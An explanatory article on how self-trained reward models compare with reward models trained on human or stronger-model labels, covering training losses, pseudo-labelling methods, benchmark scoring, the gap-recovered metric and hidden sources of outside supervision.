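# Comparing self-trained reward models with reward models trained on human or stronger-model data

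## How reward models are trained, with and without outside labels

A reward model scores or ranks answers to a prompt. Developers use its scores to train a language model or to choose among the answers a language model produces. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open-ended question, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Developers therefore train the reward model on many thousands of these choices, then use it in place of the people who made them.

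The best-known use of a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model in training, which researchers call the policy, writes answers, and the reward model scores them. An optimiser then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original policy. Best-of-n sampling is a simpler method that draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. Developers also use reward models instead of human raters to compare finished systems. Errors in the scores affect all three uses, and they can grow with use. A wider search for high scores also finds more answers whose high score is a mistake. *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in best-of-n tests on a set of programming problems, some well-known reward models picked worse answers as the number of candidates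 rose.

### Scores and verdicts

The usual mathematics comes from a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer to a prompt has a hidden quality r, and the chance that a person prefers answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their qualities:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

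The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and equal scores give one half. To build a reward model on this formula, as Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, describe it, engineers take a language model that already follows instructions and add a final layer that outputs a single number. The training data are preference pairs, each a prompt with a chosen answer w and a rejected answer l. Training lowers the average over all pairs of

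loss = −log σ(r(w) − r(l))

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks for the topic of a passage about early colour film. The paper's reward model scores the answer "Color motion-picture photography" at 7.719 and "Color cinematography" at 7.469. The difference is 0.25 and σ(0.25) is about 0.56, so the model gives the first answer a 56% chance of being preferred. If the first answer is labelled as preferred, the loss is −log 0.56, or about 0.58. If the second is, the loss is −log 0.44, or about 0.83, and training changes the scores more.

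Adding 100 to both scores would not change the loss, so only differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt are meaningful. The loss also does not depend on where the label came from. The two answers in this example are equally correct, so any label on the pair is noise, but training will still push their scores apart.

A generative judge reads the prompt and both answers together, writes out its reasoning, and ends with a verdict, A or B. Some versions give only the verdict, but the reasoning matters a good deal. Mahan and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with no training as a judge, on held-out pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. It agreed with the labels 52.25% of the time when it had to answer at once, barely better than chance, and 67.75% when it reasoned first and the team took a majority vote over 32 samples.

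Judges also need labels for training. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the dominant recipe as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 when the verdict matches the gold label and 0 otherwise. Every word of the reasoning gets the same credit, whether or not it contributed to the verdict. An older method samples many chains of reasoning and fine-tunes on those that end in the right verdict. When Mahan and colleagues tried this, accuracy stayed at 67.4%. Training on contrasts between reasoning that led to right and wrong verdicts raised it to 73.9%. This matched a scalar reward model trained on the same pairs, and the judge did better than the scalar model on a test drawn from other sources.

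A reward model's form can affect its accuracy, which matters when comparing label sources. In *GRAM-R²*, Wang and colleagues trained a scalar model and a generative judge from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same labelled data. The scalar model scored 76.0% on RM-Bench, a test of sensitivity to small differences in content and to style, and the judge scored 79.2%. However, a judge's verdict can flip when the two answers swap places, which cannot happen with a model that scores each answer separately. Finding the best of n answers also takes a judge a chain of comparisons, while a scalar model needs n independent scores.

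### Labels from people and from stronger models

Reward models have traditionally learned from human annotations. HelpSteer2, one widely used dataset, contains about 10,000 annotations, with ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) converts these ratings into preference pairs by adding them up with the recommended weights of 0.65, 0.8, 0.45, 0.55 and −0.4, respectively. Under those weights, an answer that scores one point higher than another on correctness and two points higher on verbosity ties with it if their other ratings are equal. A "human" preference label can therefore depend on the chosen weights as well as on the human ratings. Human labels are also expensive, especially for code and mathematics, where annotators must be experts, and they become outdated because they describe the answers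 of older and weaker models.

The other outside source of labels is a stronger model. UltraFeedback, a set of some 61,000 preference pairs on general instruction following, takes its judgments from AI feedback. These labels are cheaper to collect, though Wang and colleagues argue in *The Flip Side of RLHF* that they limit the student to the teacher's ability. They also make it less clear what counts as training without human or outside labels. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) points out that the closed models used as teachers, such as GPT and Claude, depend on extensive human annotation. *JURY-RL* (2026) includes methods scored by a powerful external model among those described as label-free, so a reward model can be called "label-free" even if all its judgments come from a more capable system.

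### Labels a model makes for itself

Suppose the reward model in the colour-film example labels the pair using its own scores. The longer phrase has the higher score, so it becomes the chosen answer, and training widens the gap beyond 0.25. The model becomes more certain of its existing preference without gaining any new information. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a general result that a model trained on all of its own pseudo-labels performs as it did before. A method that works has to add something to the model's own labels, and researchers have tried four kinds of addition.

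One approach is to keep only confident pseudo-labels. He et al. first train a model on a small labelled set, then have it label the remaining pairs. They keep the pairs where it assigns its choice a probability of at least 0.8, and train on them together with the original labels. They repeat this for three rounds. With Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, pseudo-labels made up 43.5% of the training data in round one and about 57% by round two. The method assumes that confidence tracks correctness, so it fails when the model is confidently wrong and the error is added to the training data as a correct label. *PerSPL* (2026), which learns the preferences of individual users, guards against such errors more carefully. It calibrates confidence on labelled examples only, and retrains the reward model from random weights after each round of relabelling, so old mistakes can carry over only through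 the labels.

Another option is to build a pair of responses whose ranking is known in advance. The developer prompts a model for a normal answer and then for one that is worse by design. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang et al.) gets the worse one by having the model answer a slightly altered instruction. If the user asked for two ocean animals, the altered instruction might ask for two river animals, and a good answer to that is a poor answer to the original. The label comes from how the pair was built, so the judge can get it wrong and learn from the error. But the label is correct only if the second answer is in fact worse, and an answer that misses the question is easier to spot than one that addresses it slightly less well.

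A judge can also be rewarded for agreeing with itself. In *ConsistRM* (2026), Liang, Liu and colleagues at Baidu sample eight verdicts on each pair of answers and average them, counting a verdict for answer A as −1 and one for answer B as +1. They then add the average of the labels the model gave the same pair in earlier rounds, and the sign of the sum becomes the pseudo-label. For example, if five verdicts favour A and three favour B, the average is −0.25. If the earlier labels average +0.5, the sum is +0.25, so B becomes the label and the five verdicts for A each receive a reward of −1. Verdicts that match the label receive +1, with a small bonus for those whose written critique resembles the others. Without the labels from earlier rounds, average accuracy over five benchmarks fell from 73.5% to 70.4%.

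The weakness of agreement as a training signal is that a model can be consistently wrong. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measured this for models that solve mathematics problems, not for judges. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 1.5 points on a standard test when trained on its own majority answers, 4.5 points when trained on the consensus of several different models, and 5.5 points when trained on the true answers. At 7 billion parameters, the gains from the model's own majority and from the outside consensus were nearly equal, at about 9 points each. Self-agreement seems to help more when the model is already good.

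The last approach grades answers that the policy produces during reinforcement learning. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang et al., May 2026) presents SAVE, a method that gives the reward model a second output, a prediction of the average score that the current policy's answers to a prompt will get, which serves as an anchor. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 answers, and SAVE subtracts the anchor from each score. Early in training, it discards answers that score within about 1.1 points of the anchor, then narrows this range until, halfway through training, it keeps every answer. It also drops prompts whose remaining answers are all on one side of the anchor. For the other prompts, training raises the scores of answers above the anchor and lowers the scores of those below it, refits the anchor to the new average, and then updates the policy with the revised scores. In the colour-film case,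 both phrases scored above the anchor of 5.375, so SAVE did not treat one as preferred and the other as rejected. An alternative method, which treats the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a preference pair, did so. That method left average accuracy on six benchmarks at about 76%, while SAVE raised it from 76.0% to 77.3%.

SAVE worked, but it is less clear why. Wang and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that a policy trained to maximize reward drifts towards answers that the reward model misjudges, and they argue that these answers are the most informative ones to train on. But an answer that the reward model overrates will score above the anchor, and SAVE will then raise its score further. The proof therefore shows that the training data contains these errors, but not whether the self-made labels correct them. The experiments do support using fresh answers, since the average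 reached only 76.5% when the policy was frozen. Oddly, using the group's mean score directly as the anchor lowered the average to 68.6%, even though the anchor is trained to match that mean. SAVE also started from a reward model that had already been trained on preference pairs, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B.

### From labelled pairs to a percentage

All the accuracies above come from the same kind of test. RewardBench, the most common one, consists of 2,985 triplets from 23 sources, each with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. A scalar model gets a triplet right if it scores the chosen answer higher, by any margin, and a generative judge gets it right if its verdict names the chosen answer. The benchmark groups the triplets under chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning, and He and colleagues report the plain average of the four group accuracies as the overall figure. Guessing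 gives 50%. After training on a quarter of the labels, Gemma-2B scored 36% on hard chat, well below chance, which He and colleagues attribute to opposite length biases in the two chat groups.

The percentage depends on the counting rule as well as the model. Judges can favour whichever answer comes first, so JudgeBench, a harder test built for them, counts an item as correct only if the verdict is right in both orders. This lowers the score for random guessing to 25%. When Liang and colleagues applied the same rule to RewardBench, the score of Alibaba's untrained Qwen3-4B model fell from 78.6% to 69.7%.

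An average can rise even when some of the benchmarks in it barely change. Of SAVE's six benchmarks, PPE Preference, the only one made of votes by human users, moved from 68.4% to 68.6%, while RM-Bench and JudgeBench each rose by more than two points. Accuracy means agreement with the labels each benchmark's builders chose, and those labels differ between benchmarks (a later section covers the benchmarks' flaws).

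Papers on self-trained reward models usually support their case by comparing two benchmark scores. The judge in *Self-Taught Evaluators* began as Llama-3-70B-Instruct and reached 88.3% on RewardBench with no human preference labels in its training loop. Wang and colleagues trained a second judge from the same seed model on HelpSteer2, a human-labelled dataset, and it reached 85.6%. The 2.7-point difference may come from the labels, from the prompts and answers, which also differed, or from a combination of these. Scores can vary even more between models trained on the same human dataset. The same results table lists a scalar reward model, also from the Llama 3 70B family and trained on HelpSteer2, at 88.8%, which is 3.2 points above the second judge.

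## What the comparison is meant to find out

The 2.7-point lead that Wang and colleagues report in *Self-Taught Evaluators* can help a developer choose a judge. It is weaker evidence on whether to stop buying human labels, because the two judges differed in more than their labels. Whether to benchmark a self-trained reward model against an externally supervised one therefore depends on what the developer wants to learn. There is a good case for each of three answers: yes, against the best model available; only if both models had the same outside information; and yes, but only as a reference line.

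### Comparing with the best model available

A developer who trains a language model with a reward model needs accurate scores. Whether the labels behind those scores came from annotators, GPT-4 or the model itself makes no difference to the finished product. The comparator for a self-trained reward model should therefore be the strongest externally supervised one the developer could use instead, whatever data it was trained on.

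Comparing a self-trained model only with its seed, the model from which training started, can make a poor product look good. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, an 11-billion-parameter Llama model learns to judge answers to questions about images. Over four rounds of self-training, its accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench rose from 49.9% to 53.9%, but GPT-4o scores 71.3% on the same test. On VL-RewardBench, the judge improved more, from 38.3% to 53.8%, and matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a 90-billion-parameter Llama model. Apart from the seed, all the models compared with the judge in the paper's main results are larger, and these are the right comparisons for a developer. If the 90-billion-parameter Llama is too expensive to run, the small judge may be a good substitute for some uses.

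The same comparators do little to answer the paper's research question, which is whether a model can generate its own training signal. The relevant result is how far the small judge's score rises above the seed's. Its distance from GPT-4o doesn't help answer the question, because differences in size, pretraining or human annotation could explain the gap. A ranking against the best available model also goes out of date as soon as a better one appears.

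### Comparing only under equal data access

Researchers who claim that a model's own labels can replace human ones are making a causal claim, that the same model would have scored no higher if trained on human labels. To test this, they need a matched comparison, in which the two reward models differ only in the source of their labels. Above all, the two models need equal data access, meaning all the outside information each received, whether directly or through its seed, prompts, filters and tuning. Otherwise a worse method can win because it started from a better seed. On the strictest version of this view, we can learn nothing about the method from an unmatched comparison, however large the difference in scores.

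Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, come close to this standard. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another and that do not contradict each other (for example, by rating A better than B and B better than A). The team fine-tuned Llama models on these labels and compared them with the same models fine-tuned on the benchmarks' own labels, human annotations or labels from GPT-4o. They warn that the GPT-4o comparator has "unfair advantages" because GPT-4o is larger and had already learned from human labels.

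They ran that comparison anyway, and I think the logic is sound.

If the side with less outside information wins, as ICM did, that information cannot explain its lead. This reasoning holds only if the losing side had the advantage wherever the two sides differed. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, each side had an advantage. The self-trained judge had no human preference labels, but it started from 20,582 selected prompts, about twice the number of annotations in HelpSteer2.

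Unlabelled prompts are cheap to collect, so a self-training method can use far more of them than annotators could label. Giving both methods the same 10,000 prompts isolates the effect of the labels but hides this difference, which may be self-training's main practical advantage. Experimenters also cannot equalise everything at once. Two runs with the same number of training examples will usually differ in total compute, because self-training uses extra compute to produce and filter its labels.

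### Using the supervised model as a reference line

On the remaining view, the comparison deliberately uses unequal data, because self-training is meant to save labels. The developer wants to know how much of the benefit of supervision they would lose by not paying for it. Knowing that the self-trained model is 80% accurate is not enough, because training on human labels might have given 81% or 95%. The developer also needs the seed model's score before self-training and its score after full supervision. The result can be useful even if the self-trained model does worse than the supervised one.

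Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024) use their comparator in this way in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*. Their method, SER, trains a reward model on 15% of a labelled dataset, then retrains it over several rounds on its own confident pseudo-labels. The comparator is a model trained on all the human-labelled data, a choice the paper justifies in one sentence by saying that SER uses only part of that data. On HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B scored 56.9% with 15% of the labels, 68.56% after SER, and 70.45% with every label.

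The paper also compares labelling costs, using a Google Cloud rate of 11 cents per 50 words. Having humans label every example costs 66.8 cents per example, while SER costs about 10 cents, almost all of it for the initial human labels. The self-labelling adds only about 0.04 cents. Full human labelling therefore costs about 57 cents more per example and gains 1.89 points of accuracy. Using GPT-4o for the initial labels instead lowered the cost to 0.2 cents and the accuracy to 67.64%, but GPT-4o is also an outside source.

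SER with 60% of the human labels scored 71.83%, more than the model trained on all of them. But the cost comparison doesn't include a model trained on that 60% alone, so SER's contribution to the score is unknown.

How much the accuracy gap matters depends on the use. Huang and colleagues trained chat models with both reward models and compared their answers on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks. With Llama 3 8B, the chat model trained with SER's scores won 30.0% of the comparisons, lost 35.6% and tied the rest. Some developers would accept that difference to save 85% of the labelling budget.

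Authors often compare against several kinds of model at once. *Self-Taught Evaluators*, for example, reports RewardBench results for the two models trained on HelpSteer2 and for unrelated leading models such as GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Wang and colleagues justify self-training on the grounds that human labels are costly and soon go out of date, so the comparison with the judge trained on HelpSteer2 from the same seed model tests their case most directly. A win over GPT-4 matters to someone choosing a judge, but it is little evidence about whether human labels were necessary.

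### What a difference in scores contains

It helps to write a reward model's benchmark score as a function of everything that went into it:

S(seed, prompts and answers, labels, training method, compute)

A published comparison subtracts one such score from another, and often several of the five inputs differ between the two. In an invented example with two seeds, A and B, only the seed and the labels vary, while the prompts and answers, training method and compute stay the same.

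| Seed | Before training | Trained on its own labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 86 | 88 |
| B | 65 | 70 | 80 |

Suppose researchers self-train seed A and compare it with an existing human-supervised model built on seed B. They report 86 against 80, a lead of 6 points for self-training, even though human labels work better on both seeds. Adding and subtracting the score of seed A with human labels splits the lead into two parts:

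86 − 80 = (86 − 88) + (88 − 80) = −2 + 8

Self-made labels cost 2 points on seed A, and the better seed added 8.

Subtracting the seeds' initial difference from the final lead does not isolate the effect of the labels. Seed A began 10 points ahead, and subtracting 10 from its lead gives −4. The sign is right, but the labels' effect is −2 on seed A and −10 on seed B. The correction assumes that seed A's advantage stays at 10 points whatever the training labels, but it is 8 points with human labels and 16 with self-made ones. Statisticians call this an interaction. One plausible cause is that a better seed also writes better labels. The two published scores are not enough to correct for an interaction, so someone has to train the missing models.

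There is evidence of such interactions. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Wen and colleagues found that ICM's labels did moderately worse than the benchmark's own labels with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and about as well with a 70-billion-parameter one. A matched comparison on the smaller model alone would have made ICM look less promising.

Equally accurate labels can still have different effects on a model. Wen and colleagues compared ICM's labels with a set that had random errors but the same overall accuracy. Llama models given ICM's labels as examples in the prompt did substantially better than those given the randomly corrupted ones. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, better fit the model's understanding of the task. This experiment used prompting instead of fine-tuning, so the size of the effect may differ in ordinary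 reward-model training. Still, it is a reason not to treat two label sources as equivalent just because they are equally accurate.

### Gap recovered

The reference-line approach has a standard summary number. Gap recovered is the self-trained model's gain over the seed, divided by the supervised comparator's gain over the same seed:

gap recovered = (self-trained − seed) / (supervised − seed)

A value of 0 means self-training added nothing, and a value of 1 means it added as much as supervision did. For SER with Llama 3 8B on HH-RLHF, using the model trained on 15% of the labels as the seed, the value is (68.56 − 56.9) / (70.45 − 56.9), or 0.86.

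The measure comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The team, at OpenAI, wanted a way to study how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, then fine-tuned a larger model on those weak labels. To get a ceiling, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels. Their version of the ratio, "performance gap recovered", was

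(large model with weak labels − small model) / (large model with correct labels − small model)

On 22 language-classification datasets, the largest models often recovered more than half the gap. On the preference data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, the larger model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

Comparing this 10% with SER's 86% would be a mistake. In the OpenAI experiments, 0% is the accuracy of the small supervisor, so a student that copies all its supervisor's answers recovers nothing, whereas in a self-training experiment 0% is the accuracy of the seed. These baselines are the same only when the labeller and the seed are the same model, as in SER. The labels also differ greatly in quality, since SER's labeller is as large as its student, while many of the OpenAI supervisors were far smaller than their students.

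Researchers still use the 2023 formula. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) describes it as a commonly adopted criterion, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) repeats it unchanged.

### Where gap recovered misleads

A ratio of two differences can be misleading even when all three scores are accurate. Huang and colleagues report the accuracies below, and the last column shows the ratio calculated from them.

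| Dataset and base model | 15% of labels | SER | All labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Llama 3 8B | 56.9 | 68.56 | 70.45 | 86% |
| Summarize, Mistral 7B | 55.84 | 65.49 | 63.56 | 125% |
| StackOverflow, Mistral 7B | 68.8 | 70.1 | 70.4 | 81% |
| StackOverflow, Llama 3 8B | 69.0 | 70.8 | 69.0 | undefined |

A value of 125% means that the comparator's score was not the upper limit of what supervision can achieve. A weak comparator raises the ratio without any improvement in the self-trained model. On the Summarize dataset, Mistral 7B trained on all the labels scored about 5 points below the 68.61% that Llama 3 8B reached with the same labels. Mistral may be a worse base model for this task, or the training settings may have suited it badly. Huang and colleagues tried several confidence thresholds for SER but describe only one learning rate and one number of epochs for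 training reward models. If better settings had raised the Mistral comparator to 68.61%, SER's gap recovered would have been 76%.

On StackOverflow, the gap is so small that minor changes in score greatly alter the percentage recovered. Training the Mistral model on all the labels improved it by only 1.6 points over training on 15% of them. If the model trained on all the labels had scored half a point higher, the gap recovered would have been 62%, and if it had scored half a point lower, 118%. With Llama 3 8B, 15% of the labels was already enough to match full human labelling, so there was no gap to recover and the percentage is undefined. Huang and colleagues count this case as SER surpassing full human labelling by 1.8 points.

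The ratio can also mislead when the differences are negative. Suppose a seed scores 70, self-training lowers it to 68 and supervised training lowers it to 66. The formula gives −2 / −4, or 50% recovered, although both kinds of training did harm. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats the ratio as invalid whenever the weak model beats the supposed ceiling. A negative ratio has a clear meaning when supervised training helped and training on model-made labels hurt. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports this for 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, where the larger model performed worse than the weak model that had labelled its data.

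The seed's score can be misleading too. Suppose a self-trained model scores 80 and a supervised one 85. Gap recovered is 86% (30/35) if a careless prompt leaves the untrained seed at 50, but 67% (10/15) if a better prompt raises the same seed to 70. Wen and colleagues guarded against this by using a highly optimised prompt for their untrained baseline, but its accuracy was still often no better than guessing. In such cases, part of the gain may come from learning what the task is, which even poor labels might teach. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024), which also reports very low scores before fine-tuning, found that differences in gap recovered between weak supervisors were not informative and relied on plain accuracy instead.

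Correct labels can also raise the ratio if they are used to choose when to stop training. When Burns and colleagues stopped at the step that scored best against the correct labels, gap recovered rose by around 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 on the language datasets. They call this cheating, because a method that is supposed to work without those labels could not use them this way.

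The figure also applies only to the test it was measured on. SER's Llama 3 8B model trained on UltraFeedback recovers 105% of the gap on that dataset's own test pairs, but 79% on RewardBench. The 79% is based on the paper's overall RewardBench averages, which do not match the four group scores printed beside them. Using the plain mean of the group scores gives 109%. UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4, so none of these percentages measures recovery of human supervision.

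The reference line needs trustworthy labels, but the case for self-training is strongest where there are none. Burns and colleagues could calculate a ceiling only because they chose tasks with labels they could treat as correct, and they acknowledge that nobody will have such labels for tasks humans can't evaluate. They also warn that their models had seen human-level work on the chosen tasks during pretraining, which may have made the relevant abilities artificially easy to draw out. Models may therefore be able to do without a larger share of supervision on tasks people can check than on tasks people can't.

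## Where outside supervision enters a "self-trained" reward model

To judge whether a comparison is fair, we need to know what outside information the self-trained model received. Claims such as "without human annotations" usually cover only one step, the labelling of preference pairs. Human judgments, or those of a stronger model, can reach a reward model at eight points:

1. the pretraining text from which the seed model learned language
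2. the seed's post-training, in which developers teach a pretrained model to follow instructions and behave as people want
3. the prompts
4. the source of the answers to those prompts
5. the labels that mark one answer as better
6. the filters that decide which examples to keep
7. the written instructions that tell a judge what to look for
8. the choice of training settings and of a checkpoint, one of the copies of the model that developers save during training

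*Self-Taught Evaluators* is a good case to follow through these steps, because Wang and colleagues describe most of its inputs in detail.

### The seed model

A language model first learns by predicting text, most of which people wrote. Some of that text contains judgments about answers, such as a forum reply that corrects an earlier one. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a substantial part of the supervision usually credited to human preferences may already be present in large collections of text. Pretraining text can also come from other models. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a second stage of pretraining with a larger share of synthetic data.

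Post-training adds supervision more directly. The seed model in *Self-Taught Evaluators* was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. It scored 75.4% on RewardBench before any self-training, about two-thirds of the final judge's margin over chance. Wang and colleagues list as a limitation that their method assumes a capable seed model that is reasonably well aligned with human preferences. They did not test the method on smaller models.

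Small seed models have often been distilled from a stronger model as well. For ConsistRM, Liang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B and the 4B, 8B and 14B versions of Qwen3. Alibaba put only its flagship Qwen3 models through full four-stage post-training. It distilled the smaller ones, including these three, from Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on the family's vision-language models, describes the two phases of this distillation. The small model first trains on answers that its teachers wrote. It then writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each next token (a word or part of a word) closer to the teacher's.

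This kind of distillation gives the student the teacher's probabilities at every step of an answer, which is more information than a preference label's single choice between two answers. The Qwen3 developers report that it also produced better results than the four-stage process, with a tenth of the computing time. Human judgments entered earlier, when the developers prepared the flagship models' first stage of post-training. They generated solutions with an earlier model, QwQ-32B, and had people check the answers to problems on which it kept failing. So even if a judge built on Qwen3-4B receives no verdicts from a stronger model during self-training, the model it started from learned from a teacher at least eight times its size.

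### Prompts and answers

Wang and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Prompts don't indicate which answer is better, but they do give the reward model information about what people ask. The method also accepts a whole dialogue as a prompt, so some training examples may contain ChatGPT's earlier replies, though Wang and colleagues don't report how many do.

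They then had Mistral's Mixtral 22Bx8 Instruct sort the prompts by category, and kept only the reasoning prompts. The choice of category had a large effect. After one round of training, a judge trained on WildChat's reasoning prompts scored 83.5% on RewardBench, and one trained on its coding prompts scored 79.4%. Both were trained on pairs constructed the same way, without human preference labels. The 4.1-point gap is larger than the final self-trained judge's 2.7-point lead over the judge trained on HelpSteer2. Some of the gap may be due to the number of coding prompts, which Wang and colleagues do not give.

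Mixtral also wrote both answers to each prompt, along with the altered instruction used to produce the worse one. Wang and colleagues do not make clear whether Mixtral did this in every round. In one passage they say it wrote the answers, but in another they describe using the previous round's judge to generate new preference pairs.

When the better and worse answers have different authors, a reward model can learn from differences in length and style as well as accuracy. Having one model write both answers avoids this problem. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to prefer human captions to model-written captions for the same images. The two sets of captions differed in all three ways, and the reward model scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, below chance. In their main method, Li and colleagues therefore make the worse caption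 by editing the human one, for example by changing a red fence to a blue one.

### Labels

*Self-Taught Evaluators* gets the worse answer in each pair by having a model respond to an altered instruction, so the label is known in advance. But the researchers still had to decide what a worse answer should look like. Their judge scored 83.8% on RewardBench with altered instructions and 80.7% when they asked a model for a bad answer directly. The rule for making answers worse is therefore a form of supervision, though it requires one prompt template instead of thousands of annotations.

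Li and colleagues found that such a rule can also determine what a reward model is good at. They split their caption edits by whether CLIP, a model that matches images with text, could detect them, and trained a reward model on each group. The two models had similar benchmark accuracy but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucinations, which are false claims about an image.

A generative judge also needs examples of reasoning. Wang and colleagues sampled 15 judgments for each pair and kept one whose verdict matched the constructed label, dropping the pair if none did. They also balanced the number of verdicts for A and B. Mixtral wrote the judgments for the first round, and in each later round the Llama judge from the previous round wrote them. Every round trained the original Llama seed afresh, so Mixtral's reasoning was direct training data only in the first round. It still influenced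 the second round indirectly, because the judge trained on it wrote that round's reasoning.

Mixtral may have contributed a lot to the improvement or almost nothing. After one round, a judge trained on Mixtral's answers and judgments scored 83.9%, while one trained on answers and judgments from Llama alone scored 81.4%. By those figures, Llama alone could produce 6 of the 8.5 points gained in the first round. But in a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues report 83.5% after one round on synthetic data they describe as generated with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which would reduce Mixtral's contribution to 0.4 points. They do not explain the discrepancy, and they report no Llama-only run beyond the first round, so it is unclear whether Llama could have reached the same final score alone.

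### Filters

A filter that only removes data can still pass on information from labels. Liang and colleagues present ConsistRM as a way to train judges without human annotations, and its training rewards come from the model's own verdicts. But the preference pairs came from HelpSteer3, a dataset with human labels, and an appendix says that they removed every example on which all eight of the model's outputs matched the ground truth. This left 13,236 examples for Qwen3-4B, 12,098 for Qwen3-8B and 10,340 for Qwen3-14B. The larger models presumably lost more examples because they agreed with the human labels more often.

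Suppose the seed chooses answer A all eight times on each of two pairs, but annotators preferred A in the first pair and B in the second. The filter removes the first pair and keeps the second, which it could not do without the human labels. If the seed is unanimous on a pair that survives the filter, its verdict must be wrong, so anyone who knew the rule could recover the human label by reversing that verdict.

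ConsistRM does not exploit this, and a pair of this kind starts out with the wrong pseudo-label. The filter lowers the initial accuracy of the pseudo-labels because it removes pairs that the model always judged correctly. It probably helps by concentrating training on pairs the seed model cannot yet judge reliably. GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Liang and colleagues used, learns from differences in reward between outputs for the same example, so the answer reward provides no training signal when all eight verdicts are identical. A filter without labels could have removed every unanimous pair for this reason, but the human labels made it possible to remove only those the model judged correctly.

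Human labels helped filter the pairs ConsistRM trained on, but did not determine which verdicts it rewarded. Liang and colleagues report no run without the filter, so its effect on the final scores is unknown. They also used a separate model, Qwen3-4B-Embedding, to award ConsistRM's small bonus for similar critiques.

### Instructions, checkpoints and settings

A judge's instructions contain human views about what makes an answer good. Wang and colleagues used the standard prompt from MT-Bench and RewardBench, which has instructions to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the order and length of the answers. Their judge therefore trained on the same instructions it would receive in the RewardBench test. ConsistRM's prompt has a similar list, plus an instruction for the model to write down two to four criteria of its own before comparing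 the answers. Neither team reports how much the wording matters.

Developers must also choose which checkpoint to use. Wang and colleagues saved one every 100 steps and chose among them by accuracy and position bias on a held-out set, but they do not say where that set's labels came from. In a side experiment that mixed synthetic pairs with HelpSteer2's training data, they chose the checkpoint using HelpSteer2's human-labeled validation examples and held-out synthetic pairs. Some of those synthetic pairs concerned safety, and the safety data they describe elsewhere in the paper has labels based on human preferences.

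If checkpoint selection in the main run used only pairs labelled by construction, it added no human judgments. If it used HelpSteer2's validation examples, human labels helped select the final judge, and the scores that Wang and colleagues report on those examples would be too high.

Design decisions can bring in labels in the same way. Wang and colleagues' main method uses the option that scored higher on RewardBench in each of three comparisons: reasoning prompts over coding prompts, altered instructions over direct requests for bad answers, and Mixtral's data over Llama's. They say they chose reasoning prompts because they expected these to be challenging, but they do not say whether they made the three decisions before or after seeing the scores. If they decided afterwards, RewardBench's labels influenced the method that was then tested on RewardBench.

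The effect of using outside labels to make a design choice depends on the choice. Li and colleagues keep a vision-language model fixed and train only a small scoring layer that reads from one of the model's internal layers. They chose which layer to read from using Multimodal RewardBench, a benchmark with preference labels, and the chosen layer scored 5.8 points higher than the last layer. Choosing among 540 combinations of learning rate and other training settings changed the benchmark score by only 0.03 points. They disclose the use of labels, treat Multimodal RewardBench as development data, and rely on two other benchmarks to show that the method transfers.

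### Training on web documents

Fan and colleagues use much less outside input during training than the judge-based methods do. They join web pages about mathematics into a long stream of text and cut it into chunks of 1,536 tokens. The first 512 tokens of each chunk are the prompt, and the remaining 1,024 are the chosen answer. The rejected answers are the endings of the other chunks in the same training batch. A batch of 32 chunks therefore gives each prompt one chosen answer and 31 rejected ones, for 992 comparisons per batch. They train on every pair with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, plus a small penalty on scores far from zero. Training uses only 11 million tokens, or about 7,200 chunks.

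One page in the data describes a room with a floor of 24 by 48 feet and a diagonal of 56 feet, asks for the room's height, and then gives the correct answer, 16 feet. If the page is split between the question and the answer, the reward model learns to score the page's own answer above text from other chunks. A person worked out that answer, but no person or model compared it with an alternative. This is not strictly self-training either, because the labels come from the documents, not the model.

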